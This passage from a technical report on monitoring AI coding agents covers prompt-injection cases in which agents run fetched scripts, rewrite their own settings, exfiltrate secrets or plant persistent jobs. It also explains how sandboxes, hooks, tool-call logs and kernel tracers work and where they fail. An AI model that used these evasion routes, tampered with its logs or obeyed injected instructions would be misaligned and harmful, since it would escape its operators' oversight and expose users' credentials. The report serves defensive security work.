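A careful reader of the setup script would notice that it runs whatever it fetches, so Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file in the repository would pass review seems too generous. They also say that network monitoring would show only a domain lookup, but the shell then opened its own connection to the attacker's server. A record of processes could link that connection to the setup script, and the script to the agent's tool call. They give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

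### An agent that could write its own settings

As Check Point and Google Cloud found, opening a project can be enough to run commands stored in its files. AWS's advisory *CVE-2026-10591* (June 2, 2026) reports that Kiro's agent could write such files itself. Before version 0.11, the agent's file-writing tool could change files such as the editor's task list, so injected instructions could use a file write to run a command. The only fix AWS offered was to upgrade.

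Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, reports a separate flaw in Kiro. The file at fault lists the user's Model Context Protocol servers and the command that starts each one. Kiro could write to this file without approval, and it automatically started any server that the file listed. In the demonstration, the user had approved only the fetching of a web page. A warning about the changed configuration sometimes appeared, but Kiro loaded the new file whatever the user answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts. Fishbein confirmed that version 0.11.130 fixed the flaw. (Hyrax gives this flaw the number CVE-2026-10591, but Fishbein says that Amazon decided not to issue a number for it.)

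A monitor that tracks only shell commands would miss this attack, because the agent never requested one. The evidence would be a file write to a sensitive path, after which the editor started a new program. Kiro has since changed its defaults. According to its *What's new in 1.0*, the agent can now read files in the workspace and run read-only Git commands without approval, but needs approval for everything else.

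### Listing an agent's privileges

An operator can find most of these paths in advance by listing what the agent's processes can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends checking which folders are writable, which credentials are within reach and which network connections the environment allows. The Cline and Kiro cases show that an operator should also look for files that other programs will use later. A fuller inventory has seven steps:

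1. List every program that the harness starts and the account it runs under. Include file tools, connected servers and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain points.
2. List everything the agent reads and who can write to it.
3. List the commands that run without approval. Permission to use a package manager, a test runner or a programming language is in practice permission to run any program.
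4. Find the secrets that the agent's processes can read, and look up what each one permits. Cline's nightly tokens could also publish production releases.
5. Try to connect to public, internal and local addresses from the agent's environment.
6. List every writable file or cache that another program will later load or run.
7. Mark the actions that nobody can undo.

The operator should run these tests through the agent, because commands that a user types directly into Claude Code usually run outside its sandbox and so don't show what the agent can reach. The operator should also update the inventory whenever someone adds a tool, a token or an automated job.

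The table below shows an inventory for an imaginary coding agent that works on a JavaScript project and runs on a developer's laptop without a sandbox.

| | What the agent can reach | What the work requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs read | Project files, instruction files, issues, web pages, package documentation, command output | Project files, command output, some documentation |
| Commands | Any program the developer can run, with tests and package installation needing no approval | Tests, package installation, Git |
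| Secrets | An SSH key, an npm publishing token, a cloud key, and a GitHub token for all the developer's repositories | A GitHub token for one repository |
| Network destinations | The entire internet, the company's internal services, local databases | The model provider, the npm registry, GitHub, one test database |
| Files that run later | Agent and editor settings, shell startup files, Git hooks, project code | Project code |
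| Irreversible actions | Publishing packages, sending data out, deleting files that have no backup, deleting cloud resources | None without a person's approval |

Anything in the middle column without a counterpart on the right is a candidate for removal. In this example, running the tests requires neither the publishing token nor the cloud key, so the developer could remove both. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) recommends checking whether agents inherit a developer's full credentials or have their own restricted account.

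### What each restriction stops

Removing one privilege usually blocks only some of the paths open to an injected command. The next table compares three common restrictions: a sandbox that limits file access, credentials that expire quickly and permit only a few actions, and a list of permitted network destinations.

| Path | File sandbox | Short-lived, narrow credentials | Limited outbound network |
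|---|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials | Blocks the files that the operator lists | Makes a stolen credential useless once it expires | No effect |
| Sending data out | Keeps protected files out of reach | Reduces the value of stolen secrets | Blocks servers that are not on the list |
| Persisting after the session | Blocks writes to startup files and schedules | Ends stolen access to services | May cut off a program left behind, if the limit covers it |
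| Changing the agent's settings | Blocks shell commands, but possibly not the harness's file tool | No effect | No effect |
| Using other services | Hides credentials stored in protected files | Limits which actions are possible, and for how long | Blocks services that are not on the list |
| Entering software that others install | Protects release files outside the project | Prevents later use of a stolen publishing token | Little effect if the package registry is on the list |
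| **Work it prevents** | Installing system-wide tools, editing files in other projects | Publishing by hand with a stored token, jobs that outlast the credential | Open web research, downloads from new sources |

Some products combine file and network restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, lets commands write only to the project and a few other folders, and blocks direct network connections. Judging by Anthropic's documentation, this would have stopped the 0DIN attack, because both the domain lookup and the attacker's shell needed a direct connection. But when a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may request to rerun it outside, and some settings allow this without asking the user. An operator who relies on the sandbox should disable these retries.

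The sandbox also interferes with ordinary work. Docker and most database clients do not work inside it. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't directly reach a database running on the developer's machine, so `npm test` would fail if it needed one. Users can exempt particular commands, but an exempted command has the user's full access. If it runs a script that the agent can edit, the agent can use that script to run any command outside the sandbox.

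A sandbox around the shell would not have stopped the Kiro attacks, which used a file tool. Claude Code's file tools, connected servers and hooks also run outside its shell sandbox, and Anthropic does not consider that sandbox sufficient for unattended work. The alternative is to run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine, but this has limits too. Cline's triage agent ran on a temporary machine, and the attack probably got out through a cache that the machine shared with more privileged jobs. Cline has since stopped using this cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

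Short-lived credentials would have helped more in that case. The maintainers removed the vulnerable workflows eight days before the unauthorized release, so a token stolen through them would have had to last at least that long. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, although an attacker could still have published something while the release job ran.

An operator can also keep the real credential out of the sandbox. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder and have a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, insert the real value into requests to approved servers, so a stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. An injected command can still send harmful requests to an approved server, so the credential should permit as little as possible.

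How well network limits work depends on how specific the list of allowed domains is. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out. The site hosts content from many people, and by default the proxy checks only the server's name. In Bargury's reconstruction of the Cline attack, the injected command loaded its code from GitHub. Allowing only GitHub would not have blocked that download, but the same limit on the nightly release job could have stopped that job from sending the tokens to an outside server.

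Removing the shell would have been the simplest fix for the triage agent. Khan recommended allowing it only to read files and use the few GitHub commands the task required. Without a shell, such an agent can't run code to reproduce a reported bug, but it can still read the report, search the source code and write a reply. Cline's maintainers removed their triage agent and said any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell.

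## Recording the tool calls

The public archive preserved the injected Cline issue but not the tool calls the triage agent made after reading it. A log of tool calls would supply that record, and it is one of the easier parts of a runtime monitor to build because every call already passes through the harness before it runs.

### Where to intercept a call

The most direct place to record a tool call is inside the harness. Agentao, a harness that Jin and colleagues built, gives every proposed call a stable identifier. It writes one event when it decides whether to allow the call, another when the call starts, and a third when it ends. If the policy denies a call or the user cancels it, the log still contains the decision and the outcome. Those entries are worth keeping because a refused call may be the only trace of a failed injection. Jin and colleagues describe this design but do not measure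 how well it works.

Operators usually can't rewrite a commercial harness, but they can often attach a hook that runs just before each tool call. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all provide hooks, which can log, modify or block a step before it happens, according to the online guide Agentic Software Engineering. A hook that runs after the call can record the result but can't prevent the call's side effects.

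A third approach works for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. The operator puts a proxy between the harness and the servers, and the proxy records each request and reply as it relays them. It doesn't record calls to the built-in shell, because those don't pass through it.

Some operators instead put a gateway between the harness and the model provider. The gateway can record the model's requests and the results it reads back, because both pass between the harness and the provider. It can't record approval decisions or anything the harness does without involving the model. Agentic Software Engineering used to recommend gateways but now says they have lost their visibility, because agents edit files and contact connected servers from within their own environment. That seems too strong, since a gateway can still record the requests and results.

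| Interception point | What it can record | Who could alter or avoid the record |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Requests, decisions and results | The harness's developers, and any process that can write to its files or its log |
| Hook | Requests, and results if a second hook runs afterwards | The same, plus anyone who can edit the settings that list the hooks |
| Proxy on another machine | Calls to the connected tools behind it | The proxy's administrators; a shell command could avoid it by contacting a service directly |
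| Gateway to the model provider | Requests and the results returned to the model | The gateway's administrators; programs that run without the model never reach it |

The agent's own commands could alter a local log. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that an agent with full developer permissions and automatic approval can write to any file. An injected command could therefore remove a hook from the settings or delete lines from the log. A log in the developer's home directory is good enough for investigating mistakes but is weak evidence after an attack.

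### Prempti, a monitor built on a hook

Falco is a security project that checks events on servers against written rules. On May 12, 2026, its developers introduced Prempti, an experimental project that applies the same rule engine to an agent's tool calls, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco. Prempti supports Claude Code, and support for Codex is planned.

As Grasso explains in *Introducing Prempti*, a hook runs before each tool call and passes the request to Falco through a local connection. The request includes the tool's name, the command or file path, and the working directory. Falco compares these with its rules and returns one of three verdicts:

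- **Allow:** the call proceeds.
- **Deny:** Prempti blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation, which the agent can show to the user.
- **Ask:** the user decides.

The default rules cover access to files outside the project, sensitive paths such as SSH keys, and attempts to disable the agent's sandbox. They also cover dangerous commands, tampering with connected tools and skills, and changes that could outlast the session. Many of these rules depend on matching text. Grasso's example rule against one dangerous kind of command lists three ways of writing it, while CNCF's version lists seven, so a rule's coverage depends on how many variants its author thought of.

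Prempti enforces its rules by default, but Grasso recommends running it in monitor mode for a few sessions first. In this mode it evaluates and logs every call but blocks none, so the operator can see which rules would interrupt ordinary work.

Prempti's main limitation is that it receives the command the agent declares but no information about what the command then does. In Grasso's example, an agent writes, compiles and runs a malicious program. Prempti would log the compilation and the launch, but not the program's actions. In the 0DIN demonstration, such a monitor would have logged the setup command but missed the domain lookup and the attacker's shell. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* says that coverage is strongest for structured tools, such as those for reading or editing files, where the request names the path. For other tools, Falco's developers recommend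 tracing system calls as well.

Grasso also says that Prempti is not a sandbox and that an agent may find a route the hook does not cover. Prempti runs under the user's account, so it needs no administrator rights, but a program the agent starts may have enough privileges to change Prempti's files. Prempti's logs stay on the same machine unless the user forwards them. A health command sends an artificial event through the system and checks the verdict, which helps an operator tell an idle agent from a broken hook.

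### The contents of one record

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a cloned project running. The agent reads the README and a page of documentation, then installs a package. The table shows a possible record of that installation and the question an investigator could answer from each field after an incident.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | `s-4127` | Which other calls belong to the same task? |
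| Call identifier | `s-4127-038` | Which approval, processes and result belong to this call? |
| User request | "Get this project running" | Did the user ask for anything like this? |
| Tool | Shell | Which part of the harness ran it, and did the sandbox apply? |
| Arguments | `npm install @example/login` | What exactly did the model request? |
| Working directory | `/home/ana/shop` | Which project's files and settings were in effect? |
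| Identity used | Account `ana`, npm token no. 7 | Whose privileges did the command have, and which credentials need replacing? |
| Sources read so far | AGENTS.md, README.md, one documentation page, each with a hash | Where could the instruction have come from, and which other agents read it? |
| Approval | Allowed by rule 12, version 3; no person asked | Who or what let it run, and which rule needs changing? |
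| Result | Exit code 0, output stored separately, effect not checked | What did the model read next, and what does anyone know about the outcome? |
| Time | Decision, start and end, in UTC | What was happening on other systems at that moment? |

The list of sources is the hardest field to fill in. The harness can record which files and pages it placed in the context, but not which of them influenced the model, so the list only narrows the search for the source of an injection. It should begin with anything loaded before the user's first request, such as instruction files and tool descriptions. Entries should stay on the list after the harness replaces old messages with a summary, because the summary may repeat an injected instruction.

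A source's name is not enough to identify what an agent read, because the contents can change. In the Cline case, someone changed the issue's title minutes after opening it, and in the 0DIN demonstration the attacker could replace the text at any time. An investigator can compare hashes, which are short values computed from the contents, to check whether two agents read the same version, but needs a stored copy to see what that version contained.

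The identity field should contain a credential's name or number, never the credential itself. GitHub's logs can show that someone used a token, but connecting that use to one agent session requires the agent's log. If one agent delegates to another, the second agent's records should also name the session that started it, as they do in Agentao.

The approval field should record whether a rule, a person or a model made the decision, and include the version of any rule or model used. Without the version, an investigator might test the call against a policy that has changed since the incident.

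The harness should log the decision before the command starts. If it waits until the call ends, a command that crashes the harness may leave no record. If the start and end are logged as separate events, an investigator would find a start without an end and know which command to examine.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes the records programs produce about their own activity. Its basic record, the span, describes one operation with a start and an end. If different harnesses use the same field names, an operator can search all their logs with one query.

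OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI include a span for executing a tool. An April 2026 version of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation name on this span, plus an error type if the call fails. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the session and the agent's name and version on a separate span for the agent.

| Field in the sample record | Counterpart in OpenTelemetry's April 2026 version |
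|---|---|
| Call identifier and tool name | Recommended on the tool span |
| Arguments and result | Optional, with a warning about sensitive content |
| Session identifier | On the agent span, when available |
| User request | Optional, as part of the messages sent to the model |
| Time | The start and end of the span |
| Sources read so far | No dedicated field, though recorded messages allow a partial reconstruction |
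| Working directory, operating-system account, approval | No dedicated field on the tool span |

With the default settings, a shell-using agent could therefore produce a thousand spans that record its use of the shell but none of the commands it ran. This is enough to measure how often tools fail or how long they take, but investigating an incident would require the optional fields, which have to be enabled in advance. The conventions leave out content by default because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems where that is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span.

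The conventions are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 moved them to their own repository. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, says that the new repository still had no official release as of August 21 and that its contents are still marked "Development". He also points out that the spans appear only if the harness or an added component produces them. The conventions cover the Model Context Protocol and describe how to pass an identifier with a call so that the harness's and server's records can be matched.

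An operator can adopt these names now and add custom fields for the working directory, identity, sources and approval. The operator should then record the version of the conventions in the log, because field names may change before the first release.

### A reply is not proof of an effect

The result field contains what the tool returned, and the world may be in a different state. Zihao Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, starts from a request that reaches a server and takes effect, but whose response gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, exactly as it would if the request had never arrived. If O is what the agent can observe, then

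O(effect happened) = O(effect did not happen).

If the agent retries the payment, it may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the payment may never happen. A more capable model can guess better, but it can't reliably choose the right action when a completed payment and a failed one look the same.

An npm installation can run a package's script and then fail on a later step, so an error message does not mean that nothing happened. A successful exit does not show that a command was harmless or that everything it started has finished. In the AgentSpy experiment, the altered skill returned success after stealing a credential. A shell command can also start a background program and return while that program is still running.

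Wang tested changes to the tools' interfaces with models from three families, keeping the tasks and injected failures the same. One change, which made an operation safe to repeat or refused a write based on outdated information, reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50 points. Checking the final state before reporting success reduced false reports about the outcome by 27.8 points, although the reduction varied a lot between models. Wang injected the failures deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

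A log can preserve the uncertainty about whether a call took effect by separating three outcomes: a reply arrived, no reply arrived, and a separate check confirmed the effect. For a published package, the check would be a query to the registry. The log can also give each intended operation an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that two payments with the same identifier can be recognized as a possible duplicate. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol includes an extension that lets an agent check the status of a long-running task. Wang notes that the protocol still can't determine whether repeating a particular write is safe, or what evidence would prove that the write worked.

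### Secrets, retention and tampering

A complete log of tool calls collects secrets from every project the agents work on. A command may contain an access token, and its output may include a customer's data or a private key. Agentao redacts the events it passes to other programs, but Jin and colleagues still advise operators to protect its logs as sensitive data.

Redaction works best before the record leaves the harness, because a secret that reaches the log server may already be in its backups. The recorder can replace each secret with a keyed hash. An investigator can then tell that the same credential appeared in two sessions, but someone who steals the log can't test guesses against the hash without the key. Pattern matching will miss secrets in unfamiliar formats, so access to the recorded arguments and results should stay restricted even after redaction. The log also contains any injected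 text the agent read, which could mislead a model later asked to summarize the log.

Deleting records early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. In the Cline case, 20 days passed between the injected issue and the unauthorized release. A log kept for 14 days would have lost the agent's response to the issue six days before the release, when people first had a reason to look for it. Boyu Wang notes that OpenTelemetry leaves the retention period to the operator. A reasonable compromise is to keep arguments and results for 90 days and the remaining fields for a year, with a way to suspend all deletion once an investigation begins.

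Append-only storage accepts new records but does not allow changes to old ones. Agentao's replay log is append-only in format, but its threat model excludes a fully compromised operating-system account. To protect the log from the agent, the recorder should send each record to another machine, using a credential that can add records but not read, change or delete them. The agent's other credentials should give no access to that machine.

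A hash chain makes later changes detectable. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a hash function, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

with each record. Changing one record changes its hash and every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole file could recompute the chain or cut off its end, so a separate system needs to keep the latest hash and the number of records. None of this prevents a compromised harness from sending false records or going silent. Regular test events, like Prempti's health check, can reveal the silence.

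The operator also has to decide what happens when the log server is unreachable. Holding every call would stop all work, but running every call would let an attacker cut the connection and act unrecorded. One option is to hold only commands that publish, delete or send data, and to run the others while storing their records locally until the connection returns.

### A day's log volume

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each completes five sessions a day with 100 tool calls per session. That makes 1,000 sessions and 100,000 calls a day. Assume each call adds 5 KB of arguments and results, plus 2 KB for the other fields across its decision, start and end events.

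| What the log stores | Average per call | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fields other than arguments and results | 2 KB | 200 MB |
| Arguments and results, stored once | 5 KB | 500 MB |
| The accumulated arguments and results, stored again after every call | 252.5 KB | about 25 GB |

The last row is for a recorder that saves the model's entire input at every call. After the first call the history contains 5 KB, after the second 10 KB, and after the hundredth 500 KB. For n calls that each add m kilobytes, the total is m × n(n + 1)/2, compared with m × n when the log stores each item once. At 100 calls, the log that repeats the history is 50.5 times as large. Summarizing older messages would reduce the difference, but storing each message once and referring to it by its identifier avoids the repetition. Each record should likewise add only new entries to the list of sources.

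Without the repetition, the company's log grows by 700 MB a day. Keeping arguments and results for 90 days takes 45 GB, and keeping the other fields for a year takes 73 GB. The total of 118 GB would fit on an ordinary laptop, so the reason for deleting tool-call records sooner has to be privacy rather than the cost of storage.

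## Recording what commands do to the machine

A recorder in the kernel logs the system calls made by a package's installation script and the process that made each one, so it can show what the script did once it started, unlike a tool-call log.

On Linux, a process usually starts another program in two steps. It copies itself with `fork` or `clone`, and the copy calls `execve` to replace itself with the new program. Programs open files with calls such as `openat` and contact servers with `connect`. The kernel carries out these calls, so it can record which process and account made each one and whether it succeeded. This works for any program, including one the agent has just compiled.

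### Four ways to record system calls

strace is the simplest to use. According to Arch Linux's manual page, it runs a command and records the name, arguments and return value of each system call. It relies on a debugging facility that pauses the program at every call, which is slow. In a database benchmark in *Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (2023), the program took 1.71 times as long under strace, but only 1.04 times as long under Sysdig, a tracer that works inside the kernel. strace has a faster mode that pauses only at selected calls, but *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (2019) notes that this mode can't attach to a program that is already running. strace is better for rerunning one suspicious command on an isolated machine than for continuous monitoring.

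Linux Audit is the kernel's built-in logging system. As *Ellipsis* (2022) explains, the kernel compares each event with the operator's rules, puts a record of any match in a buffer, and lets the program continue. A background program called `auditd` collects the buffered records for storage. If records arrive faster than `auditd` can collect them, the buffer overflows and some are lost.

eBPF lets an operator load small programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs. Before accepting one, the kernel checks that it will finish and that it uses memory safely. An eBPF program can attach to tracepoints, which are fixed places in the kernel intended for tracing. With a kprobe it can attach to nearly any kernel function, and with a uprobe to a function inside an ordinary program. Tracepoints change less between kernel versions, while kprobes reach more of the kernel. These probes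 are mainly for observation. They can kill a process, but the action that triggered the probe may already have taken effect.

Security hooks are the points where the kernel checks whether an operation is allowed, for example before it opens a file or makes a connection. An eBPF program attached to a hook can log the operation or refuse it by returning an error, as the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) shows. The Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes Vigil, a monitor that uses these hooks to check an agent's attempts to open files, make connections and start programs. If Vigil refuses an attempt, the program gets a permission error instead of the open file or connection. Vigil needs Linux 5.7 or later, with these hooks enabled at boot.

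Security hooks also give a more reliable record than system call tracing. A program can sometimes change a system call's arguments after a tracer has read them, so the log may name the wrong file. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of Linux system calls take at least one argument that can be changed this way. Security hooks resist this because they run after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments.

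Houssel and colleagues also measured how much CPU time each kind of eBPF program added. Recording new processes added between 1% and 1.3% when they logged only the start of each operation. Creating 50,000 files had the highest overhead, at 7% to 9%. But a probe at the start of an operation runs before the kernel decides whether to allow it, so a complete record needs another probe at the end. Adding one raised the overhead of the most efficient probe on the file workload from 7.01% to 10.01%. A single program on a security hook recorded both the request and its outcome with 7.27% overhead.

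| Method | Cost | Detail | Can it refuse an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| strace | High, because it pauses the program at each recorded call | Every call, argument and return value of the traced processes | Not in normal use |
| Linux Audit | High if it records all file operations | System calls and some security decisions across the machine | No |
| eBPF probes | Low for processes and connections, higher for files | Nearly any function in the kernel or in an ordinary program | Usually only by killing the process |
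| eBPF on security hooks | Similar to probes, and lower once the record includes the outcome | Operations that need permission, but not always the exact system call | Yes, before the operation takes effect |

For an agent, a sensible combination is tracepoints for process events and security hooks for files and connections. Running the agent in its own container reduces the overhead, because Linux 6.0 and later can attach a security-hook program to one control group, the set of processes that belong to a container. When Houssel and colleagues ran a monitored container beside an unmonitored one, recording new processes this way added 0.45% overhead, compared with 0.85% when the program ran for both containers and discarded the events it didn't need.

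### Lost events

A recorder can appear to have low overhead because it is losing events. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (*eAudit*, 2024) tested four recorders on two demanding benchmarks, one that handled many small files and one that repeatedly started the same small program. They knew how many system calls each benchmark would make, so they could tell when a recorder missed some. Sysdig captured everything only after they slowed the benchmarks to about a third of their normal speed. Linux Audit lost nothing, but it slowed one benchmark about fivefold and the other about eightfold. Their own eBPF recorder, eAudit, lost no events even at peak load and had an overhead of 4.5% on the same benchmarks.

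Houssel and colleagues later confirmed that eAudit loses no events, but they measured a higher overhead of 12% on a file workload. The other four research systems they tested lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to respond, so it rarely produces events at such rates for long. It does so when it compiles a large project or installs hundreds of packages, and a malicious installation script would run at such a time.

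One missing event can ruin an investigation. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a study of tracing on Android, notes that losing a single `connect` call breaks the link between a suspicious download and the server it contacted. A recorder should therefore count the events it drops and log the count, so that an investigator can tell an incomplete record from a period of little activity.

A recorder can also lose events after capturing them. Sekar and colleagues found that Linux Audit held about 80,000 records in memory at a time, or about a second of activity on a busy machine. An intruder with enough privileges could erase these records before they reached the disk. Sending records promptly to another machine protects all but the most recent ones.

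### Which events to record

Sekar and colleagues recorded 80 system calls, including every read and write, to reconstruct how data moved through the whole machine. Three minutes of their file benchmark produced 9 GB of logs with Sysdig and 26 GB with Linux Audit, but a monitor for an agent can start with fewer events.

| Event | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts, changes program or ends | Process number, parent, start time, account, program, arguments, exit code | Which tool call led to the events that follow |
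| A process opens a file | Full path, and whether it is for reading or writing | Access to keys, changes to settings |
| A process renames or deletes a file, or changes its permissions | Old and new path or permissions | Lost work, a downloaded file that is about to run |
| A process opens a connection or starts listening for one | Remote address, both port numbers | Data leaving the machine, a way in for an attacker |
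| A process looks up a domain name | The name and the answer | Which service an address belongs to, data hidden in the lookup |
| A process changes its privileges, loads kernel code or attaches to another process | The old and new privileges, the code or the other process | An attempt to escape or disable the monitor |

As with refused tool calls, the recorder should keep operations that the kernel refused and mark them as refused.

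Leaving out individual reads and writes saves most of the space but makes it less certain what a script did. The log will show that a script opened a private key and then contacted a server, but not whether it read the key or sent it. Logging the total bytes sent over each connection when it closes helps rule out some possibilities, because a 2 KB upload could contain a key but not a customer database.

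### Following the agent's child processes

Program names are a poor way to find an agent's activity. An agent runs `node`, `git` and `python3`, but so do the developer and the developer's editor. Vigil follows the process tree instead:

1. When a process starts the agent's main program, such as `claude`, Vigil adds its process number to a list in the kernel.
2. When a process on the list creates a child, Vigil adds the child's number.
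3. When any process opens a file or makes a connection, Vigil ignores the event unless the process is on the list.
4. When a process on the list ends, Vigil removes its number.

The last step matters because Linux reuses process numbers. Without it, an unrelated program could receive an old number and appear in the agent's record. The log should also store each process's start time with its number, so that an investigator can distinguish two processes that used the same number.

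As an alternative to the list, the monitor in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) can attach its mark to the kernel's data about a process. The kernel deletes the mark when the process ends.

The recorder should note a process's parent when the process starts. Some programs start a child and exit immediately, and Linux then assigns the child a new parent, often the system's first process. A tool that looks up the parent later would find no connection to the agent, and one that lists running processes every second would miss a script that finishes in a few milliseconds.

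### How AgentSight links effects to requests

A process tree shows that a script came from the agent, but not which request to the model led to it. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2025, is designed to link the script to the request without any changes to the agent.

AgentSight starts with the traffic between the harness and the model provider. This traffic is encrypted, so a recorder on the network can't read it. But the harness passes prompts to an encryption library as readable text, and the library returns responses as readable text. AgentSight places uprobes on the library's functions for sending and receiving, and copies the text there. Responses arrive in many small pieces, which a program outside the kernel puts back together.

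AgentSight records what the agent's processes do. It uses a tracepoint to detect each program that starts, which lets it build the process tree, and kprobes to record system calls such as `openat2` and `connect`. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree.

AgentSight then joins the two records using three signals. Process ancestry links an event to the agent. Timing links the event to a model response if it follows within a short window, which Zheng and colleagues set at 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching links the two if a filename, web address or command from the response appears in the arguments of a later system call.

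Suppose the model's response contains the command `npm install @example/login`, and the harness starts a shell with the same command 80 milliseconds later. All three signals link the shell to the request. Four seconds later, the package's installation script contacts an unfamiliar server. The server doesn't appear in the model's response, and the time window has closed. Only ancestry still links the connection to the request, because the script descends from the shell that ran the command.

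Timing is the weakest of the three signals. If the developer takes ten seconds to approve the installation, even the shell starts outside the window, and AgentSight has to rely on the matching command. A longer window would include the shell, but also more unrelated events. If the harness runs two commands at once, their windows overlap and only the arguments can separate them. Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but don't measure how often the links are correct.

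An operator who already has a tool-call log can match the system-level record to it instead. The log gives the time each command started, after any approval, which makes matching easier. AgentSight's method is more useful when the harness keeps no log or an attacker may have changed it. The method also captures the full prompt, including any web page or file the model had just read.

In the last stage, AgentSight gives the combined trace to a second model, which looks for signs of an attack and explains what it finds.

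### The injection test and its limits

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on their README attack, in which hidden text on a web page leads a coding agent to send out the machine's list of user accounts. The text presents the command, which reads the list from the system file `/etc/passwd`, as a build step.

AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering everything from the request for the web page to the upload. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. This shows that the method can connect a page the model read to a file uploaded from the machine, and that a model can recognize the attack from the trace.

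The test covers one injection scenario that the researchers designed themselves, so it doesn't show how well AgentSight would detect attacks in general. The researchers also report no false-positive rate. Many ordinary programs open `/etc/passwd` to look up the name for an account number, and building software from source often involves fetching files from several servers. Operators would soon switch off a monitor that flagged such builds, so they need to know how the second model scores a few hundred harmless builds.

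The test had no comparison system either. A simple rule that flags uploads to unfamiliar servers might have caught the same attack without reading the prompts. Zheng and colleagues describe two other cases, in which AgentSight revealed an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents that blocked each other's access to files. These cases show other uses for the record but provide no evidence about attacks.

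The researchers measured the slowdown separately, by timing Claude Code with and without AgentSight on three tasks, each run three times. With AgentSight, understanding a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a repository 0.4% longer, for an average of 2.9%. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds, so its 4.9% is a difference of 1.1 seconds, which ordinary variation in the model's response time could easily produce.

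### Later evaluations

In October 2026, Bao, Liu and colleagues, who had built a competing system, measured AgentSight's overhead again in *AgentLoupe*. They ran three similar tasks five times each with a newer version of Claude Code. The overhead varied by task but again averaged 2.9%.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
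| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

AgentLoupe has more overhead because it links effects to requests differently. It assigns each new prompt a number in the kernel and attaches that number to the process that sent the prompt. Child processes inherit the number. When a numbered process writes a file, the file receives the number and passes it on to any process that later opens or runs the file. AgentLoupe therefore doesn't need a time window and can follow effects outside the agent's process tree.

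Bao and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, which the agent had not started, later ran the script. The script then opened a connection for an attacker, and AgentLoupe traced that connection back to the user's original request. In their other demonstration, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

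Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight would miss both links, because neither the scheduler nor the later session belongs to the process tree of the agent that wrote the file. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they have left a side-by-side comparison on such cases to future work. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a real one. False links are a serious risk here, because a number that spreads through every shared file will eventually connect everything to everything else.

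Cui and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Warden, also passes marks through files but doesn't read the model's traffic. In their test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. Its overhead was 0.2% to 3.5% on an artificial workload. The marks exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, which could easily happen between runs of a monthly script.

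Other researchers have begun to use such records for enforcement. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to traced effects, such as a `git commit` inside a script the agent wrote earlier, with an overhead of 1.9% to 8.4%.

None of these later studies tests AgentSight on a wider set of injections or reports how often it raises a false alarm. The evidence that system-level recording has acceptable overhead is therefore much better than the evidence that it detects attacks.

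### What system-level recording misses

Background jobs are hard to link to an agent even when the kernel records them. An agent can ask the scheduler, the service manager or Docker to start a program, and the program runs as a child of that service. A recorder that follows only the agent's process tree won't record it. The operator can record the whole machine and link events through files, as AgentLoupe does, or flag every request an agent makes to these services.

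A more basic limit is that monitoring the local kernel reveals little about effects on other machines. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, notes that calls such as `connect` and `write` are visible in the kernel, but actions such as "send email" or "query database" are not. If an agent deletes a table in a remote database, the local kernel records a connection and perhaps a few hundred bytes, much as it would for a harmless query. Even when the database runs on the same machine, the database server, rather than the agent's process, changes the files on disk, and it handles requests from many programs.

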